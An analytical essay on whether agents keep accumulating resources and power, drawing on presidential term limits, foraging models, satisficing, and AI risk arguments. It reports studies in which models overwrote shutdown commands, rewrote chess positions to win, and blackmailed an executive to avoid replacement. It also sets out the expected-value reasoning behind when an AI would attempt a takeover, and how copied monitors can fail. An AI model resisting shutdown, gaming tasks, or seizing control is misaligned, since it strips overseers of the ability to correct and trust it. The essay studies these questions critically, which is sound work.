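About a third of presidents who reach the end of their last term try to stay, but this says little about people in general. Suppose that 1% of adults would cling to power if they had it, and that such people are 50 times as likely as anyone else to seek and win a presidency. They would then make up

(0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 34%

of presidents. A trait that hardly anyone has could account for every attempt in the survey.

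Some of the presidents who left office had wanted to stay. Ghana's Jerry Rawlings admitted that he had wanted to overstay but never tried because he knew he would fail. Leonid Kuchma of Ukraine said he ruled out a third term because he was a realist and didn't want his country to become a pariah. If a third of presidents try to stay, and half of those who want to stay don't try because they see no realistic chance, then two thirds want to stay.

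Presidents in consolidated democracies rarely evade term limits, Versteeg told UVA Law, her university's law school. They may care more about democratic rules, or they may expect parties, courts and voters to stop them. Germany, which has no term limit for chancellors, provides a partial comparison. Helmut Kohl and Angela Merkel each governed for 16 years, but Kohl left only when he lost an election, while Merkel chose not to run again.

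Some presidents accept term limits because they expect to return. According to the constitutional scholars Dixon and Landau, would-be authoritarian presidents comply more readily with a limit that lets them come back later than with a permanent ban. Others keep some influence through their families. Joko Widodo left the Indonesian presidency on time in 2024, but his son became vice-president the same day, after the constitutional court had relaxed the minimum age for candidates.

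Presidents who leave before they have to are better evidence of willingness to give up office. Chissano is one example, and Nelson Mandela is another. Mandela served one term as president of South Africa although the constitution allowed two, and he would almost certainly have won again. However, he was 80 when he left, and a trusted colleague from his own party took over.

### Retirement and dismissal

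Outside politics, most people accept interruption with little resistance. American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million workers in a typical month, and hardly any refuse to leave. They have little power to resist, since the company can cancel their passes and stop their pay. They also have less reason to resist than political leaders do. A dismissed accountant may be angry and short of money, but she doesn't expect to go to prison and, unlike a president, she can look for similar work elsewhere.

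Voluntary retirement is stronger evidence, because nobody forces the worker out. Since 1986 federal law has stopped most American employers from making people retire at a fixed age, yet most Americans still stop working in their sixties. Some leave because of ill health, and pensions make it easier for the rest to go. Many also want time for other things, and few have a project at work that would fail without them.

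University professors often do have such projects. Until the end of 1993, a legal exemption let American universities make them retire at 70. After it expired, many more professors stayed past that age. They were much like the colleagues who had retired on schedule a few years earlier, so many of those colleagues had probably left more because of the rule than because they were ready to stop. Some of those who stayed wanted to finish their research, but others may have needed the salary or enjoyed being professors.

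## Whether one goal that never satiates undoes the rest

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a single unsatisfied want is enough to make a powerful AI system accumulate resources without end. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare two human wants. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but once she can breathe she stops worrying about oxygen and has no reason to stockpile canisters at home. Her wish to improve the world has no such limit, because she would keep improving it for as long as she saw cheap and easy ways to do so. Her wants as a whole therefore don't satiate, even though one of them does.

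An AI system might meet nearly all its goals with the energy from one nuclear power plant and still prefer to spend the rest of the universe's resources on the one goal that remained. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a goal that looks finite can fail to satiate. The agent may never be certain that it has reached the goal, so it can always use more resources to become slightly more certain. It may also want to protect what it has achieved until the end of time, for instance against aliens who might arrive in millions of years. In their example, an AI system that wants only to paint one car red could keep checking the color and building defences against anyone who might paint it blue.

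They also think that the messier an AI system's goals are, the likelier it is that at least one of them is impossible to satisfy fully. If an agent has 50 wants and each independently has a 95% chance of satiating, the chance that all of them do is only about 8%. But an agent with more wants also has more to lose. *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some goals, such as preserving biodiversity, conflict with using up every resource. If each of the 50 wants independently has a 5% chance of being one that unlimited accumulation would damage, the chance that at least one is comes to about 92%. That want would still have to outweigh the one that never satiates.

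### Wanting more and acting to get it

The argument about adding wants together is sound when an agent gives up nothing to get more resources. Even after the agent has satisfied its other wants, it should take another unit, because that unit still helps with the want that remains.

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe asking people who claim to have no vast ambitions whether they would consider wiping out malaria if a friendly genie could do it and would truthfully list the side effects. Someone who says yes wants a very large change in the world. But the genie removes the effort, danger and unpleasant surprises, which are much of what keeps people from attempting large changes.

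Board games also remove these costs. According to *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, many people who seem lazy grab lots of resources when they play one, so their usual passivity reflects a lack of easy opportunities rather than of interest. But the players know they aren't hurting anybody, so we can't tell from a game whether they would take resources from real neighbours.

Cappelen and colleagues used the example of nation-states to argue that, outside a game, an agent acts on a want only if the want outweighs the downsides of acting.

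### One gamble and three remaining wants

Suppose an agent has satisfied every want but one. Its utility, a number for how well things are going by its own standards, is 0.99. It can gamble everything on an attempt to gain a million units of resources, and if the attempt fails its utility drops to 0. If p is the chance of success and v is what the extra resources would be worth to it, it does better by gambling when

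p × (0.99 + v) > 0.99

The value of v depends on how the remaining want scales with r, the resources gained. A bounded agent values these resources at 0.01 × r/(1 + r), which keeps rising but never reaches 0.01. A logarithmic agent values them at 0.01 × ln(1 + r), so once r is large, each doubling adds about the same amount. A linear agent values them at 0.01 × r, so every unit is worth the same.

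| Remaining want | Value of a million units | Chance of success needed for a million units | Chance of success needed for a trillion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 0.01 | 99% | 99% |
| Logarithmic | 0.14 | 88% | 78% |
| Linear | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.00000001% |

None of these wants ever satiates, so all three agents are insatiable in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. Yet the bounded agent refuses a gamble with a 98% chance of success, while the linear agent accepts one with a 0.02% chance. Someone who gave them only small gifts couldn't tell the agents apart, because a hundredth of a unit is worth almost exactly 0.0001 to each.

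The weight of an unsatisfied want matters as well as its shape, but a small weight restrains a linear agent only until the prize is large enough. If the agent valued each unit at 0.00000001 instead of 0.01, a million units would be worth only 0.01 to it, and it would need a 99% chance of success, like the bounded agent. For a trillion units, it would again gamble on a 0.01% chance.

### When there is little to lose

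A very strong agent may be much more likely to succeed. If the bounded agent has a 99.9% chance of success, it should try, because trying has an expected utility of 0.999 and staying put has one of 0.99. Failure may also reduce its utility by less. An agent with hidden backup copies might keep a utility of 0.98 after a failed attempt, and would then need only a 50% chance of success.

If an agent's other wants will stay satisfied whatever it does, even a tiny remaining want determines how it acts. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* acknowledges a related danger: an AI system that wanted to disempower its developers could concentrate on doing so once they had satisfied its easily satisfied wants. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still harvest resources from far beyond, to run computers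 that work out better uses for the planet and to build stronger defences around it.

Gathering resources from empty space harms nobody, so the danger to people depends partly on whether the agent would also take the resources they use. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that it would, because leaving them even a tiny amount would mean having less itself. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. He compares asking a superintelligence to spare that much to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse.

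But by the same numbers, very little concern for people would be enough. The linear agent with a million units values that fraction of its resources at about 0.000005, so it would leave people the sunlight if it valued their survival at any more than this. The argument still applies to an agent that cares nothing for people, or that could satisfy its concern for them without leaving them alone.

An agent whose wants are all satisfied might still attack people to protect what it has. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could fear that humans would build a rival superintelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival will reduce the agent's utility to 0. Trying to remove the threat is then worthwhile if the attempt has more than a 95% chance of success, even though success would bring the agent nothing new. They also note that an agent satisfied by a few solar systems would begin gathering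 resources on Earth and could make it uninhabitable.

### Checking and guarding without end

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers whether a more modest goal would prevent endless accumulation. John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes two versions. Designers could ask for a range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips. Bostrom answers that this agent, like the one with 32 paperclips, would keep working to become surer of its success. Designers could instead let the agent stop when it was 95% likely to have succeeded. Bostrom doubts this too, because the agent might reach 95% by a method that people wouldn't find natural. That is a reason to worry about what the agent does before it stops, but it doesn't show that the agent would never stop.

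How long an agent should keep checking depends on how much energy or risk each check involves. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, the agent starts with a 1% chance of having failed without noticing, and each check halves this chance by finding and correcting errors. The first check is worth 0.005 and the tenth about 0.00001. If the energy or risk involved in each check subtracts a millionth from the value, the agent should stop after 13 checks. If it subtracts a million times less, the agent should stop after 33, and it should continue forever only if checking subtracts nothing.

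Thirty-three checks could still use a lot of resources if each needed ten times as much computing as the one before and the agent had no other use for the computers. People usually have other uses for their time, and *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals* gives this as one reason they don't check endlessly. But having several goals doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop checking. In the essay's example, an agent wants an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex watch. Once it has all three, it could use all its remaining resources to make sure none of them is fake.

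A deadline can make checking useless, because a check helps only if the agent can still correct what it finds. Gallow's agent, which wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, could fetch another quart if it found that the first had never arrived. The essay therefore objects that this agent might deliver the milk quickly and then keep checking that it had arrived. An agent told to deliver the milk within ten minutes can't change the outcome once the time is up. It might doubt its clock, but so small a doubt would justify almost no further effort. Before the deadline it may still gather resources, but only those that would help within ten minutes. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, similarly notes that long-term investment is less valuable to agents with short time horizons or goals that take few resources to achieve.

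A repeating goal can also restrain an agent. Suppose it has to make exactly 10 million paperclips every year. If it seized the world's computers to recount this year's paperclips once more, people might fight back. According to the essay, their resistance is more likely to disrupt next year's production than the recount is to find a mistake. The restraint weakens if the agent becomes strong enough to ignore resistance.

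An agent that wants a car to stay red forever always faces some chance that someone will repaint it, so no deadline limits how much it protects the car. It may still have reason to stop adding defences, because a fortress would attract far more hostile attention than a red car. An agent that wants the car to be red only until Friday has no use for defences against aliens millions of years from now.

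The simplest way to end both checking and guarding is a rule that halts the agent, such as one that lets it stop once it is 95% sure of success. A program can follow this rule by stopping when its recorded estimate reaches 95%, without confirming that the estimate is right. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* raises the difficulty that the agent can't be completely sure that it is 95% sure, and so on without end. This regress begins only if the agent treats being 95% sure as another goal to verify. Even if the agent halts, any machines it built to help could carry on.

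### Agents that settle for enough

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, questions whether an AI system built to satisfice, as Herbert Simon thought people do, would stay modest. He defines a satisficer as an agent that is content when its expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood, reaches a set level. If utility is the number of paperclips and the target is nine, the satisficer is content once it is 90% sure it has made ten.

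Armstrong argues that an agent that maximises expected utility would do at least as well as a satisficer with the same goal, so a satisficer that can rewrite itself may find that becoming a maximiser is the easiest way to reach its target.

A commenter on his post gives an example. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, plays a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5 on average. A maximiser would hold out for ten and could expect nine. Sally can therefore meet her target by turning herself into a maximiser. She could also meet it by deciding in advance to refuse the nine, if she could keep to that decision.

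Other commenters object that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change. But it has no reason to avoid changing either. More generally, if a modest plan and a ruinous plan both meet the target, nothing in Armstrong's definition favors the modest one, so satisficing allows unlimited accumulation even though it doesn't require it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Can we just make it lazy?*, where a very lazy person builds a much harder-working mind to do all the work.

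Whether the target applies to the average outcome or the actual one also matters. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million paperclips, because the average is ten, which meets its target. An agent whose utility stopped rising at nine paperclips would much prefer nine for certain, though it might recount them to make sure.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their arguments about lazy people and adding wants together are simplifications. They doubt that a superintelligence would stay lazy, mainly because planning that just pursues a goal seems simpler and more stable than planning that pursues it with limited effort and also avoids creating anything that would pursue it harder. They describe this as a recurring lesson of research, which is weaker than a proof. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* describes the SatisfIA project, whose researchers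 are trying to build agents that meet set constraints instead of maximising anything.

### The shape of human wants

People's desire for money looks closest to the logarithmic case, since well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, although many people in the lottery survey chose modest prizes. For someone whose well-being followed this curve, whether a gamble was worth taking would depend heavily on what she would have left if it failed. If she would keep a tenth of her income, she should try to multiply it by a million whenever the chance of success is above one in seven. If she would keep only a thousandth, the chance must be above one in three. She should never risk all of her income, because the logarithm falls without limit as income approaches zero.

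The wish to improve the world may grow closer to linearly with the number of people helped, because the thousandth child saved from malaria matters as much as the first. A person can give this wish so little weight that she wouldn't risk her home to save one stranger, but would risk it to save a million.

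## Which limits on living agents would carry over to trained AI systems

A well-fed starling stops eating because natural selection shaped its appetite, and an AI system has no such ancestry. But a bird also leaves a half-eaten bush because there is a better one nearby, and a machine could have the same reason to move on. The table compares what produces each limit in living agents with what might produce it in a trained AI system. (Training adjusts the numbers inside a system, called its weights, until it does well at predicting text or completing tasks.)

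| Limit | Cause in living agents | Counterpart in a trained AI system | As capability grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity cost | Time and energy have other uses | Computing time has other uses | The system weighs costs better, but may also face lower ones |
| Storage loss | Theft and decay | Small for money and data, larger for computers | Weakens slowly |
| Satiation | Appetites that natural selection shaped | Only if training produces goals that the system can fully meet | The system may keep to such goals better, but can also do more to guard them |
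| Competing values | Inheritance, upbringing and social life | Human writing and training in good conduct | Need not weaken, but the system has more chances to act against them |
| Short lives and horizons | Death and impatience | Tasks that end and models that developers replace | Weakens if developers train systems for longer tasks |
| Weakness | Limited strength and intelligence | Present in current systems | Disappears |
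| External checks | Rivals, groups and laws | Developers, laws and other AI systems | Weakens unless the checks improve as well |

### Costs and losses

Charnov's rule applies to any agent, with or without an appetite, that faces diminishing returns and could use its time elsewhere. This is probably why a software agent that learned to collect apples came close to following it. But an agent has to account for what it gives up by continuing, and language models don't always do so.

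*SimulCost* (2026) tested language models on physics simulations in which every attempt added to the total computing used. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases where a model reached an acceptable answer early but kept looking for the best one, though it had been told that every attempt would count. Some models also chose much finer settings than the problem needed, while others stopped too early. The models that kept searching resemble the people who earned chocolates they never ate. Better planning should reduce both the excess and the early stopping.

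Greater capability could also reduce the opportunity cost of staying in a patch. A bird can feed in only one patch at a time. In the worked example with 9 minutes of travel, it leaves 40 of a patch's 100 units because staying longer means giving up 4 units a minute elsewhere. Suppose an AI system could put a copy of itself in every patch, and each copy used 0.5 units a minute to run. Staying in one patch would no longer mean giving up gains from another, so by the same rule each copy should stay until its rate of gain falls to 0.5 units a minute, leaving only 14 units.

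Storage losses depend on what an agent stores and who might take it, so training has little effect on them. Seeds rot, and rodents dig them up. Money and data last much longer, although computers wear out and a bank can close an account.

In the caching model, safer storage that uses fewer resources would raise the limit on reserves without removing it. When shortages average 50 days but can last any length of time, an animal that recovers 60% of its caches and uses 0.15 of an item to make each one should put away enough to recover about 69 days' food. An agent that loses nothing should store about 345 days' worth if it uses a thousandth of an item per cache, and about 691 if it uses a millionth. That thousandfold drop in the amount used per cache only doubles the reserve because very long shortages are so unlikely.

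### Natural selection or domestication

Some researchers think AI systems will develop drives for survival and resources much as animals did. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection acts on anything that varies and competes, including AI systems. Companies build many different systems, copy features of the successful ones and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects selfish systems to do best in this competition.

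*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. Under this definition, a system that helps people build smarter but less understandable successors would count as selfish, whether or not it wanted influence.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also involves variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs. The result depends on who does the selecting. People decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich call selection by people domestication, and think Hendrycks reaches his conclusion by treating it as if it were blind. They don't claim that domesticated systems are safe, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could breed AI systems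 to kill.

Breeders can get traits they didn't want, and so can AI developers. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes training language models to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media. Unwanted conduct (misalignment), such as deceptive marketing, increased in nine out of ten cases. People chose to reward success, which also rewarded some bad ways of achieving it. This supports Hendrycks's concern about competition, although the experiment didn't test for a drive to survive or gather resources.

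Domestication could also fail if a system understood how people choose between models and behaved well only until it was released. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to the argument from natural selection, but a system need not value its own survival to hide its aims. If it badly wanted to build railways and expected its developers to change that goal, it would have a reason to hide the goal from them.

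The argument from instrumental convergence does not depend on an evolved drive, and *The Selfish Machine* sets it aside. Boudry addresses it in an essay for Human Progress, where he argues that living things have goals that persist across situations, while designers can give AI systems goals that apply only while the system is running and always give way to new instructions. He points out that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate.

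The chess program is weak evidence because, unlike Omohundro's robot, it has no information that an off switch exists, and that information gives the robot its reason to act. Conditional goals are a better answer if training can reliably produce them.

Boudry also suggests a rule that sets a system's reward to zero if it ever resists shutdown. Suppose Russell's coffee robot maximises its reward and gets 1 for delivering the coffee. Let q again be the chance that someone switches it off, and let d be the chance that its designers detect resistance and cancel the reward. Its expected reward is 1 − q if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − d if it disables the switch, so it resists whenever d is smaller than q. If it is certain that someone will switch it off, it resists whenever it has any chance of escaping detection. A penalty larger than the value of the coffee would deter it more, but would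 still depend on detection.

### Goals with a target range

Developers could try to give an AI system something like satiation by penalising it during training for having too much of a resource as well as too little. Keramati and Gutkin's model of animals uses a similar reward.

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tested the idea on software agents that move around a small grid. When the agents only had to collect food, the best learning method scored 19.9, the same as a hand-written program. In another test, the agents lost points whenever their food level was too high or too low. The hand-written program scored 8.2, while an agent that moved at random scored about −91. When the layout of the grid kept changing, none of the nine types of learning agent did noticeably better than the random one, even after a million steps of training. With a fixed layout, the best scored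 −73. The agents learned to get food far more easily than to keep their food level within a range, though these averages don't show whether they usually ate too much or too little.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave similar problems to two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each step, a model received the current levels and its latest rewards, and replied with how much to add. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps on each task.

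Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to control. With two independent levels, they often behaved sensibly at first and then pushed one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to 100 for about 40 steps, but one ended 227 too high. In another, it added larger and larger amounts, up to 325 at a time, and finished almost 11,000 above the target.

In one run of a task with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku lost points through what looks like greed. The task was to divide up to 10 units a step between two totals, which started at 110 and 120. The reward for each total grew with its logarithm, and letting the totals drift apart brought a penalty. Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 and 154. Under the published scoring rule, those totals earned about 254 points over the whole run, compared with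 about 337 for finishing with 615 in each. The penalty in the last step alone was 460 points. An agent maximizing its score would have kept the totals nearly equal.

The models therefore failed to pursue the goal they had, which is different from accumulating resources because they are useful. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied the pattern of their own recent answers or fallen back on an assumption that more is better, but don't claim to know which. They illustrate the failures with selected runs and give no overall failure rates. The models also didn't always err by taking too much. In a task about harvesting a renewable resource, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, but GPT-4o mini took too little.

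Both models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes tests of whether newer models stick to an assigned goal under pressure to pursue a conflicting one, for example when running an investment portfolio for either profit or low emissions. Newer models from several families resisted the pressure much better than GPT-4o mini. But many drifted when they started from a simulation in which the goal had already switched, especially in longer simulations.

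If more capable models keep to their assigned goals more reliably, a goal with a target range could limit their resource accumulation more effectively. But a more capable system could also store more resources to protect the level it had reached, just as a jay that has eaten its fill may keep caching food.

### Satisfying cheap wants

Training may also leave an AI system with wants that its developers never intended. In its 2026 satiation proposal, Redwood Research suggests that developers satisfy such wants when doing so takes few resources, as long as they don't catch the system undermining their control. The proposal compares these wants to hunger. A good person can be hungry, but almost anyone would lie or steal if there were no other way to eat, so stable societies usually make sure that people can get food honestly.

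An AI system that seeks high scores might cheat to get them. Developers could promise it a high score after every task unless they caught it subverting their control, and add a small bonus for good work. To find out how much reward would be enough, they would offer it choices between a certain reward and a gamble on a larger one.

If the promised payment is worth 99% of what the system could get by taking control, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep paying. That threshold is about 94% if the system is 95% confident, and about 50% if it is 50% confident. The arrangement therefore relies on the system trusting its developers, who have great control over what it believes.

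The proposal lists several other problems. A system may hide what it wants because it expects developers to disapprove. In a small trial, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. A satisfied system might also work less hard, and training it to work harder could make cheap payments less satisfying, much as a taxi driver's target rises with his earnings. Payments would not remove any ambitious wants the system has. According to the proposal, a system vastly more powerful than humanity would still be likely to take control, so the payments are meant for a period when developers can still stop the systems they are paying.

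### Scruples learned from text

People learn many of their scruples from one another, and language models learn from what people have written. Thorstad thinks this gives the models enough moral understanding to avoid many of the mistakes that simpler systems make. For example, researchers trained a simpler agent to open chests with keys. It came to value keys as a final goal rather than an instrumental one, so when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. When Thorstad suggested this strategy to GPT-4o, the model rejected it because only opened chests earned points.

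But people have also written a lot about how to deceive others and gain power. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons from a Chimp* that models can learn from this writing, and that later safety training may only partly suppress what they learn. To test models' actions as well as their statements, researchers have put them in situations where misconduct would help with the task.

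In one study that Summerfield and colleagues describe, models working through maths problems received an instruction to shut themselves down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when researchers had explicitly told them not to. In another study, models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%.

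In the best-known study of how AI systems respond to being replaced, Claude was in charge of email at a fictional company. Claude found messages showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

These results are a reason not to rely on a model's statements about its conduct. The same model may refuse in one situation and misbehave in another, so the results don't show that models lack scruples. It is also unclear whether the models were protecting themselves.

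### Reading motives into behavior

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. She seemed to be combining words creatively, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Another chimpanzee, Nim, used 16 signs to beg for an orange in one of his longest sequences. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later analysed recordings of Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

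Summerfield and colleagues argue that AI researchers risk similar mistakes when they rely on striking anecdotes, leave out control conditions or describe a model's output as if its motives were known. They also object that researchers often lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future systems.

In the shutdown test, a model told both to finish the maths problems and to shut down can't always do both. If it keeps working, it may be protecting itself or just handling contradictory instructions badly. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver between them too, but nobody would see this as a threat to humanity.

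In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a version of the shutdown test with instructions making clear that shutting down took priority, and the models they tested complied. Palisade Research, which had designed the original test, later reported that some models still sometimes interfered with shutdown when given clearer instructions. Confusion about priorities therefore seems to explain some of the resistance, but perhaps not all of it.

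Critics also dispute the blackmail result. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the researchers closed off the model's other ways to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. Boudry thinks the model was playing a part in a story whose details all pointed to blackmail. If so, the study is weak evidence of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. But a model playing a villain could still do harm with real email and money, and Boudry himself thinks today's agents are too unpredictable to have unrestricted access to either.

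Researchers could separate these explanations by changing what shutdown would prevent. They could schedule shutdown before the last maths problem in some runs and after it in others, or arrange for another copy of the model to finish the work. An instrumental reason to resist should disappear when shutdown would no longer stop the work from being finished, as it does for a president whose ally will complete her railway. A model acting out a fear of death might resist in every version, especially if the scenario were dramatic.

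Without more tests like this, the evidence supports only a weak version of Thorstad's claim. Models pick up human scruples, but those scruples don't reliably control their behavior. Greater capability won't necessarily weaken the scruples, but training that rewards success above all else might. A more capable system would also face more situations in which only its scruples restrained it, and Carlsmith's conditions for seeking power would be easier to satisfy.

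### Short lives and short horizons

A person has only a few decades to use what she gathers, and most people care less about the distant future than about next week. Language models usually work on tasks that end much sooner. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that models standing in for people in economic simulations give less weight to future rewards than people do. This is only weak evidence that the models have short horizons, because a model can play an impatient person without being impatient in its own tasks.

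Longer tasks may weaken this limit. Summerfield and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete on their own doubles every seven months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a more recent figure of about four months. An agent with a year to work might have a use for computers that would take a month to acquire, while an agent with an hour would not. But a long task doesn't have to produce a goal that outlasts it. An agent could work on a bridge for a year and have no interest in what happened after the bridge opened.

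Developers regularly replace models, but replacement, like a president's term limit, interrupts a project only if the successor won't continue it. It therefore may not limit a model the way a short life limits a living agent.

### Weakness and outside control

Weakness fades as an AI system improves, but outside control can last longer, because the people and institutions that impose it can improve too.

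Simple rules can restrain current models. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), language models requested shares of a common resource. GPT-4.1 Mini had the goal of increasing the group's total welfare, yet it often asked for more than it needed when there was no limit. The overclaim ratio measures this excess, and the efficiency score is higher when the group uses the resource better:

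| Rule | Overclaim ratio | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Hidden cap | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Visible cap | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Visible cap, with a norm of requesting only what one needs | 0 | 0.93 |
| Higher prices when demand is high | 0.04 | 0.97 |

The researchers compared these rules only after seeing the results, so the differences between them are only suggestive. Still, every rule greatly reduced overclaiming, which a goal that sounded unselfish did not prevent. A cap works only if the agent can't change it, and a more capable agent might find a way to do so.

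Other AI systems could help with enforcement, as members of a foraging group do when they gang up on a bully. Ten monitors are much more likely than one to catch a misbehaving system if their mistakes are independent, but no more likely if they are copies of one model and all miss the same things. Monitors might also share the misbehaving system's goals, which would make them poor guards regardless of their number.

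People's control over copying is also an external check, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what could happen without it. AI systems that began copying themselves without permission would resemble domestic animals that had gone feral. Those better at getting computing power and avoiding shutdown would leave more copies, so selection could produce the drives that domestication had kept out. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent systems might instead plan their successors' traits, and the result would then depend on those systems' goals.
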